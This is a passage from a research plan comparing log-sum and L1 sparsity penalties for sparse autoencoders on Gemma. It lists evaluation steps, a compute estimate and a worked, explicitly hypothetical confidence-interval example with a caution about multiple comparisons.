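5. Repeat the comparison on synthetic data, once with exponential feature strengths and once with heavy-tailed ones, and report the dictionary score and F1. If log-sum wins only on heavy-tailed strengths, its value for Gemma depends on how Gemma's feature strengths are distributed.
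6. On Gemma, report explained variance, dead and dense latents, seed agreement, absorption, automated interpretability, RAVEL and sparse probing on the reserved datasets.
7. At an L0 of 100, train Korznikov and colleagues' three baselines for each penalty, also with five seeds.
8. Recompute the codes of both sets of dictionaries with one solver and one penalty. If a difference in the scores disappears, it came from the encoders and not from the atoms.

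Steps 4 and 7 require 30 runs each on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders were slightly larger and took about 12 hours each on one GPU, so the 60 runs would take about a month on the same hardware, not counting tuning.

For the analysis, subtract the L1 score from the log-sum score within each pair. Imagine that the five differences in probing accuracy are 0.012, 0.007, 0.015, 0.004 and 0.010. Their mean is 0.0096 and their standard deviation 0.0043, which gives a 95% interval of

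$$0.0096\pm 2.78\times\frac{0.0043}{\sqrt5},$$

or 0.004 to 0.015. Log-sum would be better on this measure, though two of the five pairs fall below Chanin's threshold of 0.008 and would have settled nothing alone.

Seven measures at three L0 values make 21 such comparisons, and at the 95% level about one of them would look significant by chance. We should therefore name the main measure before training, based on the purpose. For example, RAVEL suits editing a model's behaviour, and sparse probing suits finding single latents that track a concept. If log-sum wins at an L0 of 50 but loses at 200, the better prior depends on the sparsity level.
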